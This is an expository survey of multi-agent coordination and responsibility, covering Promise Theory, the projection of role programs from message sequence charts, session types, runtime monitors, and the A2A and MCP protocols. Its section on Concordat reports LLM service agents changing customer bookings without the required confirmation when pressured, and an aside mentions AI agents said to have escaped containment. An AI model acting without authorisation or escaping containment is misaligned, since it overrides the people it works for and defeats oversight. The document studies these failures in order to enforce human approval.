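In Burgess's formula for how often a customer should check on a supplier, the rate rises with the square root of the shortfall in trust, so a shortfall four times as large only doubles the checking. He derives the formula from an analogy with kinetic energy, and it would need testing on real customers.

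### The receiver decides

Burgess's Downstream Principle holds that the agent receiving a promise has the final power over the outcome, because nobody can make it accept what others offer. If a supplier fails, he writes, "the downstream agent only has its own policy to blame". Most people would blame the sender or the carrier for a missing parcel, but by this principle the fault lies with Alice's policy, because she could have ordered a second copy from another shop.

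He is right that Alice can refuse the book, but that does not make her to blame if it never arrives. She can secure the book only if she has another supplier, and many people do not have one. The fishermen in Blanes, for example, have no real second market for their catch, so it would be strange to say they should have planned better if the guild's auction failed them.

Burgess separates causal from moral responsibility. Causal responsibility depends on an actor's freedom to get the promised thing elsewhere. Moral responsibility is a human judgement about good or bad intent, which he leaves to norms and the law. By the causal definition, a customer with only one possible supplier has little or no responsibility, which seems correct. But Burgess contradicts this definition when he says that users are always responsible for their own use of a service, because nobody forced them to use it.

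Bergstra and Burgess handle the problem better. They say that if there is no alternative, each actor is responsible for its own promises. An actor that fails to find a substitute for a failed supplier might be negligent, unless it was unable to act. On this account, the rider who loses Alice's book is responsible for losing it.

The Downstream Principle is sensible advice, since anyone who cannot do without something should have a second source, but it is a poor way to assign blame.

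In August 2026, Burgess applied the principle to legal responsibility for AI agents, after reports that some had escaped containment. In his account, the language model's provider is responsible for accepting a prompt, and the software agent is responsible for acting on the model's reply. The agent's owner is ultimately responsible for the agent, and the end user has final responsibility for using the service. Once users accept a provider's terms, the provider is responsible only for serious bugs, although Burgess admits that people often accept terms with little thought. He also allows that negligence could shift the blame.

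This does not settle the case of the faulty program that bid £3,000 for lot 12. The collector owns the program, so she is responsible for it. But the auction house was downstream of the bid and chose to accept it, so the principle also makes the house responsible. Burgess expects many cases to end in a compromise between several parties, which may be realistic, but the auctioneer still wouldn't know who has to pay.

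### Promises and debts

Suppose Alice has paid and the rider loses the book. If EBook had made a commitment in Singh's sense, it would owe her the book no matter who lost it. In Promise Theory, the rider has broken a promise and EBook has not yet kept its own. Alice can trust them less and buy elsewhere, but she has no claim on either of them.

Bergstra and Burgess build on promises instead of obligations partly because an actor's promises all come from the actor itself, so it can find and remove any conflict between them. Obligations come from many sources, as when a dispatcher orders the rider to finish by five and a customer demands delivery at six. They also point out that promises need not create obligations, because some promises are lies and others are about the past, such as "I promise that I fed your cat". *A static theory of promises* (2008) adds that a law-giver cannot know whether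 people have taken an obligation to heart, and would do better to get a promise from them.

Most of these arguments count only against obligations imposed from outside. *Promises, Impositions, and other Directionals* (2014) concedes that the objection from autonomy depends on a conception of obligation that is open to question. EBook's debt to Alice does not fit that conception well, because EBook created the debt by making an offer. Singh (1999), in *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems*, wanted to put this kind of undertaking at the centre of the subject. The law-giver's problem also applies to promises, since a person can promise to obey without meaning it.

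The word "commitment" adds to the confusion because it is used in two senses. For Bergstra and Burgess, a commitment is a promise that the promiser really is committed to, and others may be unable to check whether that is so. Singh's commitments follow from the messages alone, so they are more useful in a dispute.

However, without a court or a marketplace to enforce the debt, Alice is no better off as a creditor than as the recipient of a broken promise. Either way, she can warn other customers and find another shop.

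The two theories are partly about different things, since one describes what Alice can expect and the other what she can demand. They do compete as guides to design, and evidence could help decide between them. Promise Theory would gain support if delivery systems with agreed acceptances and backup couriers lost fewer parcels than systems that relied on enforceable debts, especially where no court could reach the parties. Commitments would gain support if customers with only one possible supplier got their books or their money back more often when they had a recorded debt. The prediction about impositions could be tested by giving the same couriers some jobs they had agreed to in advance and some they had not, then comparing how many of each they completed on time. CFEngine's success does not answer these questions, because its machines have no reason to break a promise and there is nobody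 to sue if one is broken.

### Putting numbers on promises

The June 2026 version of the theory would help with such tests. In *Quantitative Promise Theory*, Burgess (2026) treats a promise as a constraint on behaviour and uses probability to describe how actors behave under it. A promise is still neither a guarantee nor an obligation, but each actor can observe and count the outcomes and form its own assessment.

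One method stores only one number. After each event, an actor multiplies its old average by a factor λ and adds the new result multiplied by 1 − λ. Suppose Alice scores the rider at 0.95, counts a delivery as 1 and a failure as 0, and sets λ to 0.9. A lost parcel lowers the score to 0.855, and a successful delivery then raises it to about 0.87. Old results gradually matter less, so a courier that improves can recover its reputation.

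Burgess also gives lower and upper limits for how long a chain takes, from the time of the slowest step to the sum of all the steps. If the van firm needs one day, the haulier two and the rider one, delivery takes between two and four days, plus the time before Alice notices the parcel. Four is the realistic figure because a single parcel goes through the steps in order. The lower limit suits work the parties can do at the same time.

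The weak point is the new definition of intent as a persistent bias in behaviour, which shows up as a stable pattern of results. This lets an observer infer intent from a record, without asking the actor. But a rider who leaves one parcel in five at the wrong door, year after year, also has a stable pattern, and it would be wrong to conclude that the rider means to do it. If Alice only wants to choose a courier, the score is enough, but she may need to know what the rider intends if she wants to hold the rider responsible.

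Burgess also acknowledges that past results are a poor guide when circumstances change, and that any threshold for calling a courier unreliable is arbitrary. Actors judge each other by standards that outsiders usually can't see, which he calls a major obstacle to modelling. Alice might drop a courier after one lost parcel while her neighbour tolerates five, so even an accurate record of the deliveries would not predict which of them will keep using the courier.

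## Roles derived from one shared script

In Burgess's delivery pattern, each party makes its own promises, and checking whether they fit together requires comparing them. Software designers often start instead with a single script for the whole interaction and derive each role's part from it, much as a theatre might give each actor a sheet with only that actor's lines and cues. Computer scientists call this derivation "projection".

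*Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (Bollig, Függer and Nowak, 2026) uses projection to coordinate agents built on language models. Its tool, ZipperGen, works from a written form of the message sequence chart, a standard telecommunications diagram with a vertical line for each participant and an arrow for each message.

### A plan that may need a review

The first example has four roles: a Planner, a human Reviewer, an Executor and an Orchestrator. The Planner receives a task, draws up a plan and decides whether the plan needs review.

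If the plan is to be reviewed, the Planner sends it to the Reviewer, which writes a critique and sends it to the Orchestrator. Otherwise, the Planner records that there was no review. In both cases, the Planner then sends the plan to the Executor, which carries it out and sends the result to the Orchestrator. The Orchestrator writes a summary from the critique and the result. Its copy of the critique starts out as "no review", so it can write the summary even if no critique arrives.

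The Planner sends the plan to the Executor immediately after sending it to the Reviewer, without waiting for the review, so the Executor may finish before the Reviewer has opened the plan. If the plan was to delete old customer records, they may be gone before the critique arrives. A designer who wanted approval first would put the Reviewer's answer before the message to the Executor in the script, and projection would preserve that order.

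To derive a role's program, ZipperGen keeps the steps of the script in which that role sends, receives or does something. It also adds one message that isn't in the script, to tell other roles what the Planner decided.

| Role | Derived program |
|---|---|
| Planner | Make the plan and decide about the review. Tell the Reviewer and the Orchestrator. Then send the plan to the Reviewer, or record that there was no review. Send the plan to the Executor. |
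| Reviewer | Wait for the Planner's decision. If there is a review, receive the plan, write a critique and send it to the Orchestrator. |
| Executor | Receive the plan, carry it out and send the result to the Orchestrator. |
| Orchestrator | Wait for the Planner's decision. If there is a review, receive the critique. Receive the result and write the summary. |

### Why the Orchestrator has to be told

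Suppose ZipperGen left out the extra message, and the Orchestrator took messages as they arrived. If the Planner asks for a review but the Reviewer is slow, the Executor's result arrives first, and the Orchestrator can't distinguish this from a run without a review. If it writes the summary now, the summary will wrongly report that there was no review, and nobody will read the critique when it arrives. If it waits for a critique instead, it will wait forever whenever the Planner has skipped the review.

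With the extra message, the Orchestrator knows that a critique is coming. Each sender has its own queue to each receiver, so the Orchestrator can leave the Executor's result in its queue and read the critique first. The Executor does the same thing in both cases, so it doesn't need an extra message.

Some scripts can't be implemented without such messages. Bollig and colleagues give the example of a loop in which A tosses a coin and B takes one step per round, until the coin lands tails. If the third toss is tails, B must take exactly three steps. But B can't see the coin, and the script contains no message from A to B. ZipperGen has A signal B at the start of each round and once more at the end, so three rounds take four signals.

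### What the theorem covers

Bollig and colleagues prove that, leaving aside the extra messages, the derived programs can complete exactly the runs that the script allows. They also prove that the programs are free of deadlock, meaning that they can still finish from any point they can reach. The proof assistant Lean has checked both results.

The hard part of the proof is that roles can be at different points in the script at the same time. The Executor may be working on the plan while the Reviewer is still in the previous part. The central lemma shows that a role that is behind can always finish the earlier part in a way that fits with what the others have already begun.

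The theorem assumes that queues deliver messages in order, that each message has the form its receiver expects, and that every loop ends. It treats a language model call, a tool call or a person's decision as a closed box that returns a value of the right kind. Bollig and colleagues don't cover calls that never return, which they leave to future work. The theorem therefore shows that a run can finish but doesn't guarantee that it will. For example, if the Reviewer never writes the critique, the Orchestrator waits indefinitely.

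The script also doesn't determine whether the critique is any good. In a second example, two language models read a patient's notes and judge whether the patient has a condition such as sepsis. They exchange reasons until they agree or reach a limit on rounds, and if they reach the limit without agreeing, the answer is "unknown". The script helps by keeping each model from seeing the other's reasoning before giving its own first verdict, but the two can still agree on the wrong diagnosis.

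A small test shows that a valid script can still give the wrong answer. ZipperGen can have a language model write a script while the system is running, then check and project it. Bollig and colleagues asked six older models for a script that divided an arithmetic problem among three calculator agents. In half the runs, the problem included a division by zero, and the answer to the whole expression then had to be 0. GPT-4.1 wrote a valid script on the first attempt in all ten of its runs, but only six gave the right answer. The faulty scripts, from GPT-4.1 and other models, applied the rule only to the division and returned −10. Three of the six models never wrote a valid script, and ZipperGen rejected their attempts before running anything.

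### Global types and local types

Bollig and colleagues' idea of projection is closely related to the one in multiparty session types, which Honda, Yoshida and Carbone (2008) introduced in *Multiparty Asynchronous Session Types*. Types let a compiler catch a mistake, such as adding a number to a name, before the program runs. Session types do something similar for conversations. A global type describes the whole conversation, and projection turns it into a local type for each role, which lists what that role sends and receives, in order. A compiler can then check each program against its local type.

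In their example, two buyers want to split the cost of an expensive copy of *War and Peace*. Buyer 1 sends the title to the seller, who sends the price to both buyers. Buyer 1 tells Buyer 2 that she will pay half. Buyer 2 will pay at most 99 for his half. If the price is 150, he accepts, sends his address and receives a delivery date. If it is 250, he quits.

Splitting this into three two-party conversations would be very awkward, because it would lose the order of events across them. Buyer 2 also has the Orchestrator's problem, since he receives one number from the seller and another from Buyer 1, and either may arrive first. Honda and colleagues give him a separate channel for each number, and their type system detects a program that uses one channel for both.

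If every program matches its local type, the conversation follows the global type, doesn't get stuck, and never delivers a kind of message its recipient can't handle. *Denotational reasoning for asynchronous multiparty session types* (McDermott and Yoshida, 2026) distinguishes deadlock-freedom from liveness, which requires that every participant trying to communicate eventually can. If the seller and Buyer 1 haggled forever while Buyer 2 waited for a price, there would be no deadlock, but liveness would fail because Buyer 2 would never receive the price.

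Projection can fail when a conversation branches. Under the simplest rule, which *Formally Verified Liveness with Multiparty Session Types in Rocq* (2026) uses, a role that neither makes a choice nor hears about it directly must have the same part in every branch. Buyer 1 passes this test because she has nothing left to do whatever Buyer 2 decides. If she had to send the seller her half only if Buyer 2 accepted, her part would differ between the branches and she couldn't know which to play. Projection would then fail until the designer added a message telling her what he decided.

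ZipperGen adds that message itself, so its projection never fails. However, every role that takes part in a branch then learns of the decision, even if the designer might have preferred to keep it from that role.

The theory has needed repairs. In a 2024 thesis, Tirore found a counterexample to one of the main theorems in Honda and colleagues' paper, the one meant to show that programs keep matching their types as a conversation proceeds. *What Is a Good Projection?* (Masters and Yoshida, 2027) sets out general requirements for a correct projection and tests twelve published methods against them. Four fail, and under those four a program can pass the type check and still lose the guarantee. These errors make computer-checked proofs especially valuable here. The proof in *Formally Verified Liveness* is the first of these to cover liveness, for conversations in which sender and receiver meet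 in a handshake.

### Which scripts can be carried out at all

A script that a projection method rejects may still be workable. Masters and Yoshida point out that "un-projectable" is always relative to a method, and that a designer can sometimes rewrite a rejected script into one that behaves identically and can be projected. The more basic problem is realisability, which is whether any set of separate programs could carry out the script without getting stuck or doing something the script doesn't allow.

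Classical session types make it easier to derive roles from a shared script by requiring that a single sender decide each branch. Many real protocols break that rule, including MQTT, a messaging protocol common in connected devices. *On the Impact of the Communication Model on Realisability* (2025) shows that MQTT can still be implemented.

Di Giusto, Lozes and Urso (2025), in *Realisability and Complementability of Multiparty Session Types*, drop the single-sender rule. Their procedure decides whether a script is realisable, provided the designer also supplies a second script describing all the runs that the first one excludes. This second script always exists when there are at most three roles or when each choice has a single sender. Some other scripts have none, and the second script may be far longer than the original.

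They also prove that any script that works with message queues works with handshakes too. In general, replacing queues with handshakes can create new deadlocks. For example, two people who each insist on speaking before they listen can exchange letters, but they can't hold a telephone conversation. The theorem shows that this can't happen to a script that is realisable with queues, so if a script fails with handshakes, adding queues won't fix it.

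Bollig and colleagues avoid the problem by, in effect, changing the script until it can be carried out. They argue that people want to write a program and have it run, and that nobody can expect a language model that writes scripts on the fly to satisfy a subtle mathematical condition. Their approach seems right for a company coordinating its own agents, but it is less satisfactory for a protocol like MQTT, where thousands of independent products already exchange a fixed set of messages.

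### Monitors for the ocean sensors

The Ocean Observatories Initiative is an American research project that collects data from instruments in the Atlantic and Pacific, more than 900 of them by 2020. Its software had to let outside programs use the instruments while preventing those programs from misbehaving. The project's engineers worked with Honda, Yoshida and other researchers in London, who turned the project's informal diagrams into scripts in a language called Scribble.

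*Practical interruptible conversations*, by Demangeon, Honda and colleagues, describes a script for using a sensor, with three roles: a User, a Controller that manages access, and an Agent that represents the sensor. The User asks the Controller for an hour with the sensor, and the Controller tells the Agent to start. The Agent then streams data to the User, who may pause, resume or stop the stream. When the hour is up, the Controller ends the session.

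Interruptions like these were a problem for session types, which had ruled out any conversation in which a message could become redundant. If the User sends "pause", data already on its way will still arrive. In Demangeon and colleagues' version, every message carries a label showing which part of the conversation it belongs to, so the receiving software can discard data made redundant by a pause.

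To start a conversation, a program sends an invitation for each role, using a file that lists who will hold it. In the example in Neykova and Yoshida's *How to Verify Your Python Conversations*, Bob is the user, Alice is the agent service and Carol is the instrument. Each takes up the role by calling a function named "join", and the exchange can start once all three have done so.

Each participant has a monitor, which builds a table of permitted moves from the local script for that participant's role. It checks every message the participant sends or receives, protecting the participant's program and the network from each other's faults. The governor in the electronic fish market also stood between an agent and everyone else, but it belonged to the house and enforced its rules. Here each monitor's rules come from a script shared by all the participants.

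The monitors added modest overhead. Ten remote calls took 0.122 seconds with the monitors on and 0.108 seconds with them off, an increase of 13%, mostly because each monitor had to build its table first. In a conversation of a thousand steps, the monitors added less than 1% to the running time.

There is less evidence that the monitors worked on difficult conversations. The team replaced the machinery beneath the project's existing library for remote calls, so the monitors checked all such calls without any change to the applications. But a remote call is only a request and a reply. When Demangeon and colleagues wrote, the team still only planned to move the more complex protocols, such as negotiation between agents. In 2014 Rutgers University began taking over the software from the University of California, San Diego, with a different framework called uFrame, and the monitors may not have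 been kept.

### Checking beforehand and checking during the run

A type checker reads a program before it runs and covers every possible run without slowing the program down. The Ocean Observatories couldn't rely on this because their software was in Python, which doesn't check types in advance, and they didn't have the source code of some of the programs that would connect. *Session Types Go Dynamic or How to Verify Your Python Conversations* (Neykova, 2013) adds that some rules are easier to check on actual messages. For example, one script limits each package of data to 512 megabytes.

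However, a monitor detects a violation only when it happens, and somebody has to decide what to do about it. Neykova's monitors can be set to ignore violations. They can also block a wrong message, but they can't supply a missing one. If the Reviewer's program crashes, there is no message to block, and the Orchestrator waits just as it would without a monitor.

Language models make advance checking harder still, since nobody can type-check what a model will do. *Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) therefore enforces a model's role by controlling which tools it has. For example, an airline's customer-service agent must get an explicit "yes" before it changes a booking. Designers usually put this rule in the model's instructions and leave every tool available. Concordat gives the model the tools for changing bookings only after the customer has written "yes" or something close to it, much as the button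 in Blanes stops working once the price exceeds a buyer's credit.

Sikaroudi tested this on 50 airline tasks from an existing benchmark, with language models also playing the customers. He told these customers to push back the first time the agent asked for confirmation, with words like "just do it and stop asking". The ordinary agent then made changes without a "yes" in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5 and in 13 of 50 with GPT-4.1. The Concordat agent never did, but this was guaranteed because the test for a violation was the same as the test for unlocking the tools. The main findings are that the ordinary agent often failed and that preventing those failures had little effect on task completion. With Haiku, the Concordat agent completed 105 tasks and the ordinary agent completed 112. With GPT-4.1, they completed 22 and 20. Neither difference was statistically significant.

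The ordinary agent kept the rule when customers were cooperative. The benchmark missed most of the agent's violations under pressure because it checked only the final state of the bookings. In the first Haiku run, 8 of the 13 tasks with an unauthorised change still received full marks.

Concordat can enforce a step without ensuring that it is meaningful. For example, it would accept "yes, but not that one" as a yes, so Sikaroudi recommends a button instead. His approach works better for decisions reserved for people. In his refund example, the model can verify a customer and propose a refund, but only a human approver can grant it. Concordat also checks specialised versions of a role against the original. If a developer writes a "fast refund" agent that skips the approval, Concordat rejects it before it runs.

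### What a party to a script accepts

Honda and colleagues describe a global type as a "shared agreement" among the parties. They have in mind programmers on one team who settle the script together and then write one role each. ZipperGen requires even less agreement, because one designer writes the script and the tool runs all the roles as parts of a single program. The human Reviewer is the only one in a position to agree to anything.

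Separate companies would have to accept the whole script, since the guarantee holds only if every company follows its part. Suppose a firm that supplies the Reviewer decides to save a message by sending a critique only when it has an objection. The Orchestrator would then wait forever whenever the Reviewer approved a plan, leaving the Executor's finished result unread in its queue. In Promise Theory or a commitment protocol, a party could at least see to whom it had broken its word. The script specifies that a critique comes next, but not who may complain if none comes or what they can claim.

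A party that accepts the whole script still has some freedom. Under the usual rules for session types, a program may handle more kinds of incoming message than its role requires, and it may send only some of the replies its role allows. A Buyer 2 that quits at every price therefore conforms, and so does one that accepts every price, although its "ok" is then not evidence that it made a decision.

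A party may also see too little of what it is accepting. In the Ocean Observatories design, an invitation needs to carry only the script for the invited role. In the reviewed plan, the Executor's part would be to receive the plan, carry it out, and send the result. A firm that agreed to this wouldn't know that a person might be objecting to the plan while the firm carried it out, or that under the script the objection couldn't stop the work. The invitation can carry the full script instead if the monitor can do the projection, and a firm that will be responsible for the Executor's actions has good reason to ask for it.

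## Roles between AI agents in the Agent2Agent protocol

Agent2Agent (A2A) is an open standard that lets an AI agent run by one organisation hand a task to an agent run by another. It specifies how the two agents find each other, exchange messages and report progress. Unlike the script for the reviewed plan, it doesn't set out the steps of the job, and the agents describe the work in ordinary text.

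Google released A2A in April 2025 and donated it that June to the Linux Foundation, which looks after open-source projects. IBM merged its Agent Communication Protocol (ACP) into it in August. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) dates the stable version to 12 March 2026. On 17 August the project moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP, the main protocol for connecting agents to tools.

### Three roles and a card

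*Key Concepts in A2A*, part of the protocol's documentation, defines three roles. The user is the person or automated service that wants something done. The client agent sends the request for the user, and the remote agent does the work and returns the result. However, each message has one of only two labels. Everything the client agent sends is labeled "user", so the remote agent can't tell from the label whether a sentence came from a person or from the client agent's own language model.

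The operator of a remote agent claims that role for it by publishing an agent card, a file that describes the agent to anyone who wants to use it and is kept at a fixed place on a website. Nobody has to admit the agent to the role, whereas the guild at the Blanes fish market had to admit buyers before they could bid.

Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*, a reference for version 1.0, lists what an agent's card contains. The card must have a name, a description, the addresses where the agent accepts messages, and a set of skills, which are things the agent is "likely to succeed at". Each skill has its own description and may have sample requests. The card can also state how a client must log in. It doesn't have to name the organisation that provides the agent, so a valid card can omit the only party that could be held responsible for the agent's work.

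The protocol enforces some parts of a card. If a card doesn't offer push notifications, for example, the agent must answer any request for them with a particular error. The protocol has no such check on skills. Ghumare advises developers that the sample requests are closer to advertising copy than to documentation, because other agents read them when deciding where to send work. An operator can sign the card so that clients can check who issued it and whether anyone has altered it. *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway* points out that a valid signature doesn't prove that the agent is safe or reliable.

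### One delegated task

In Ghumare's example, a planning agent asks a vendor's agent, which it has never dealt with, for a toll-free driving route from Mountain View to San Francisco airport. Suppose the planner is acting for a traveller called Dana.

The planner downloads the vendor's card, which lists the agent's addresses in order of preference, and picks the first one it can use. It logs in by the method the card specifies and sends the request as a line of text. The vendor's agent could reply with the route at once, without creating a task. Here it creates a task and gives it an ID, which both sides use from then on. The task is then in one of eight states. (A ninth value means that the state is unknown.)

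| State | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Submitted | The remote agent has acknowledged the task |
| Working | The remote agent is processing it |
| Input required | The remote agent needs more information |
| Authorisation required | The remote agent needs a login or permission before it can go on |
| Completed | The task has finished successfully |
| Failed | The task has finished with an error |
| Cancelled | The task stopped before completion |
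| Rejected | The remote agent has decided not to do it |

Suppose the vendor's agent starts work and then needs to know when Dana is leaving. It sets the task's state to "input required" and asks. The planner may ask Dana or answer from her calendar, since the protocol requires only a reply with the same task ID. Next, the vendor's agent needs traffic data from one of Dana's accounts, so it sets the state to "authorisation required" until somebody grants access. It then returns the route as an "artifact", A2A's word for a task's output, and marks the task completed.

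For a short job like this, the planner can wait for the answer. If the job took hours, the planner could ask for the job's status at intervals, keep a connection open for updates, or give the vendor an address for notifications.

Suppose the route includes a toll road. The task is still "completed", because the remote agent sets the state, whereas in The Coordinator the requester decided whether the work was done. The planner can't reopen the task, since any message to a finished task produces an error. It has to start a new task, which can refer to the old one.

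### What the two sides have settled

The planner and the vendor's agent have agreed on a message format, a protocol version, what each state allows, a way of logging in, and a list of errors. The software libraries for version 1.0 enforce some of this. For example, if an agent sends a status update before it has created a task, its own server raises an error.

The planner and the vendor's agent haven't agreed on what a satisfactory result would be. "Avoid tolls" is only part of a sentence in the planner's message. A skill's entry on the card can specify the media types it accepts and returns, such as plain text, but not what the text must contain. The request has no standard field for a deadline, a price or a test of success. The planner can write these into its message, but it relies on the vendor's agent to understand and act on them.

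Unlike FIPA's Request protocol, A2A also has no message for agreeing to do a task. "Submitted" means only that the remote agent has acknowledged the task. "Working" comes closer to acceptance, but the agent may still reject a task it has started if it decides it can't or won't continue. The planner therefore never receives anything it could later cite as the vendor's promise to find a route.

A2A lets an agent refuse a task without giving a reason. "Rejected" covers both an agent that can't do the task and one that won't, so the planner may not know whether to reword the request, offer other credentials or try another vendor. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* also makes one kind of refusal deliberately vague. A server shouldn't let a client distinguish a task that doesn't exist from one the client has no right to see, because the difference could reveal something confidential.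 This is sensible, but it means that "not found" may be a refusal too.

Logging in establishes who is calling, but not what the caller may do for this task. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), from a project that builds identity tools for agents, separates standing authority from authority tied to one task. AGNTCY's tools can already enforce standing authority, but enforcement of task-based authority is still in development. An A2A task carries no declared intent, so access rules that permit tools by name can't limit their use to the task's purpose. For example, a rule that lets the vendor's agent use Dana's account would also allow uses unrelated to her trip.

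The protocol doesn't specify who is liable. If Dana misses her flight, she might have a claim against the vendor, or against whoever supplied the planner, but it would rest on their terms of service or on general law. Chopra and Singh would start by defining what each message commits its sender to. A2A's designers haven't defined that for any task state, so even "completed" doesn't guarantee that the work meets the request.

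### How MCP divides the roles

Anthropic introduced the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in late 2024 to give language models a standard way to use tools and data. Its roles are host, client and server. *A Comparative Study of MCP and A2A for Inter-Agent Coordination* (Predoaia, Vu and colleagues, 2026) describes the host as the agent that deals with the user and chooses tools. The client connects the host to a server, and the server offers tools, data and reusable prompts.

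An MCP server for driving directions might offer a function with inputs for the start, the destination and whether to avoid tolls. The host decides when to call the function and what to do with the result. MCP makes the form of a request more definite than A2A does, because "avoid tolls" would be a named input instead of a phrase in a message. But *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) notes that a well-formed call to a tool named "book_flight" doesn't guarantee that both sides mean the same thing by a booking.

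In A2A, the remote agent is opaque to the client agent, which sees its card, its messages and the state of the task, but not its tools, model or plan. The remote agent may use MCP for its own tools, so a single system often uses both protocols.

Because an agent can also serve as a tool, some developers argue that MCP is enough. Predoaia and colleagues tested this by building the same system twice. One agent passes a request for a software model, such as a plan for a library database, to a second agent, which drafts the model. A third agent checks the draft's syntax, and a fourth checks whether it fits the request. If either finds a fault, the drafting agent tries again.

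| | MCP | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 1,255 | 1,898 |
| Kinds of coordination mechanism used | 4 | 10 |
| Steps for one delegation | 2 | 6 |
| Requirements met, out of 7 | 5 | 6 |

With MCP, an agent delegates work by opening a connection and calling a tool. With A2A, the client finds the remote agent and sends it a message, and the remote agent creates a task, reports progress, and sends back the result and a notice of completion. The requirements used to judge the protocols came partly from companies in fields such as banking and aerospace. Both protocols only partly met the requirement for tracing a job across several agents. MCP failed the requirement for multi-turn conversations because developers have to build their own way of tracking them.

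Predoaia and colleagues ran both systems on 30 prompts, but they compared how the systems were built, not the quality or speed of the results. They call the work an experience report on one narrow pattern. They also wrote only one program for each protocol, so some of the difference in length may come from how the programs were written. The advantage in conversations of several turns is inferred from the specifications, since none of the agents asked for clarification. Still, the result is plausible. A2A requires more work from programmers but gives them the task states in return.

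### Eon's assistant

The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* (Rachel Neriya Schifter, August 2026) is Eon's account of using A2A in a working product. Eon sells a cloud data platform, and its assistant, Buzz, answers questions about a customer company's cloud systems, sales records, support desk and call transcripts. A central agent picks a specialist agent, hands over the question and assembles the reply.

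About twenty specialist agents run inside the same program as Buzz, so Buzz can reach them with ordinary function calls. Two others had to run separately. One holds live-system passwords that Buzz shouldn't have. The other interprets each customer's data, and Eon updates that agent on a different schedule. Any agent that a customer has built and wants to plug in also has to run separately, and Eon will never see its code. Eon could have written a private interface for each of the first two, but customers' agents needed an interface that neither side had written for the other.

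The agent card was the most helpful part of A2A for Eon. An administrator at the customer's company pastes in an address and login details, and Buzz reads the card and turns its skills into a tool description for the central agent. Buzz then uses the agent's description of itself to decide when to call it. Eon added a switch that stops Buzz from choosing an agent automatically but still lets people call it by name.

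As in the Contract Net, an agent can win work by overstating what it can do. The card is even weaker evidence than the bids Fradkin and Krishnan studied, which at least included a forecast for the particular task. A card also doesn't change when its agent does badly, so Buzz could keep sending questions to a poor agent with a well-written card until an administrator stepped in.

Eon's engineers also found that A2A has no standard place to identify the person asking a question. The right answer can depend on that person, because a customer's teams may define "active customer" differently and people have access to different data. Without the person's identity, the remote agent answers as though Buzz itself had asked.

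Eon's solution puts the person's identity in the context ID, a label that groups related tasks. The remote agent reads the identity from the ID and looks up data with that person's access rights. This works because Eon runs both agents. Version 1.0 of the protocol discourages clients from making up context IDs unless they know how the other side will handle them, and a remote agent that can't accept a client's ID must reject the request. Eon couldn't count on a customer's agent to read the ID correctly, so its solution doesn't extend to agents run by different organizations, which are the reason a shared standard was needed.

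Schifter describes provenance as the biggest gap. An answer such as "Tasks succeeded 41,203 times last week" is hard for a second person to check without knowing where the figure came from. A2A has no standard way to send that information, so Eon's engineers wrote an extension that sends details of the data along with the answer. The protocol officially supports extensions, but this one helps only when the other agent also uses it.

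Eon would choose A2A again, mainly because customers can add agents without Eon writing new code. This is one company's account, published on the website of the foundation that runs the protocol, though Eon is frank about what went wrong. Engineers at Microsoft (2026) met a related problem when separate A2A agents had to answer follow-up questions. The agents shared no memory, so the engineers compared three ways of passing the conversation history between them.

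### Scoring what the protocols leave out

Kang and Diponegoro (2026), in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols*, asked whether existing protocols would let a group of agents make a decision together. They drew up six functions that such a group needs:

- membership, including admission, removal and the assignment of roles
- deliberation, meaning structured argument and reply
- voting
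- a record of dissent
- escalation to a human
- an audit record that nobody can alter unnoticed

Each protocol received two points for every function its specification fully defines, one for partial support and none otherwise, for a maximum of 12.

| Protocol | Main purpose | Partial support | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP | Access to tools | Audit | 1 |
| A2A | Delegating tasks | Membership | 1 |
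| ACP | Structured messages | Membership, deliberation | 2 |
| ANP (Agent Network Protocol) | Routing messages | None | 0 |
| ERC-8004 | Identity and reputation records on the Ethereum blockchain | Membership, audit | 2 |

No protocol fully supports any function, and none supports voting, dissent or escalation at all. A2A gets its one point because agents declare themselves through cards, which a directory can list. But publishing a card only makes an agent available, and the protocol has no procedure for admitting agents to a group or removing them.

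In Kang and Diponegoro's example, five agents decide whether a planned computer system meets a company's compliance rules. A moderator admits one of them as a sceptic, the agents cast sealed votes, and the decision goes to a vice-president if average confidence falls below 0.6. A2A could carry all these messages as text, but the protocol would not keep the votes sealed or send the decision to the vice-president.

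The scores depend on the researchers' own judgements, and some are open to question. Kang and Diponegoro give A2A and MCP no points for human escalation because neither protocol defines when a decision must go to a person. That is true, but a remote agent can pause an A2A task to ask for input, and an MCP server can ask the user a question. By the paper's own definition, these features might deserve partial credit, which would raise both scores to 2. Kang and Diponegoro also give ACP a point for its negotiation messages, such as "propose" and "counter", but Yuan and colleagues describe this IBM protocol as a simple web interface and mention no such messages. ACP had merged into A2A ten months before Kang and Diponegoro's analysis.

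Small changes like these wouldn't affect the main finding. A more serious limit, which Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge, is that they count only what a specification defines. A company could therefore have a well-governed group of agents on a protocol that scores 1. They also took their six functions largely from Western theories of organisation. None of the five protocols was designed to govern groups, so the low scores reflect work that remains undone rather than work done badly.

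Yuan and colleagues rated 18 protocols on how well they deliver messages, how well they structure them, and how far they help agents reach the same understanding of them. Most did well on delivery and structure. Few explicitly supported clarifying a request, keeping shared context or verifying a result, and at least ten had little or no support for clarification. A2A got full marks on eight of the nine measures and partial marks on verification, whereas MCP got no marks on any of the three measures of shared understanding.

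Their example is a request to book a flight to Springfield. A remote agent that notices there is more than one Springfield can set the task to "input required" and ask which one. A2A gives the agent a way to ask, but whether the agent notices the ambiguity depends on its language model. The ratings are based mainly on official specifications and publicly stated design goals, so they don't show how often agents ask.

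The survey has no measure of whether a party has committed to doing anything. For example, an agent could understand "Springfield, Illinois" perfectly and still abandon the task halfway through.

### Backers and users

The project's own announcement, *A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026), lists more than 150 supporting organisations. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built A2A into their cloud services, and business software companies such as Salesforce and SAP use it to connect their products. The announcement also lists working systems in supply chains and financial services, but doesn't include the number of tasks they handle.

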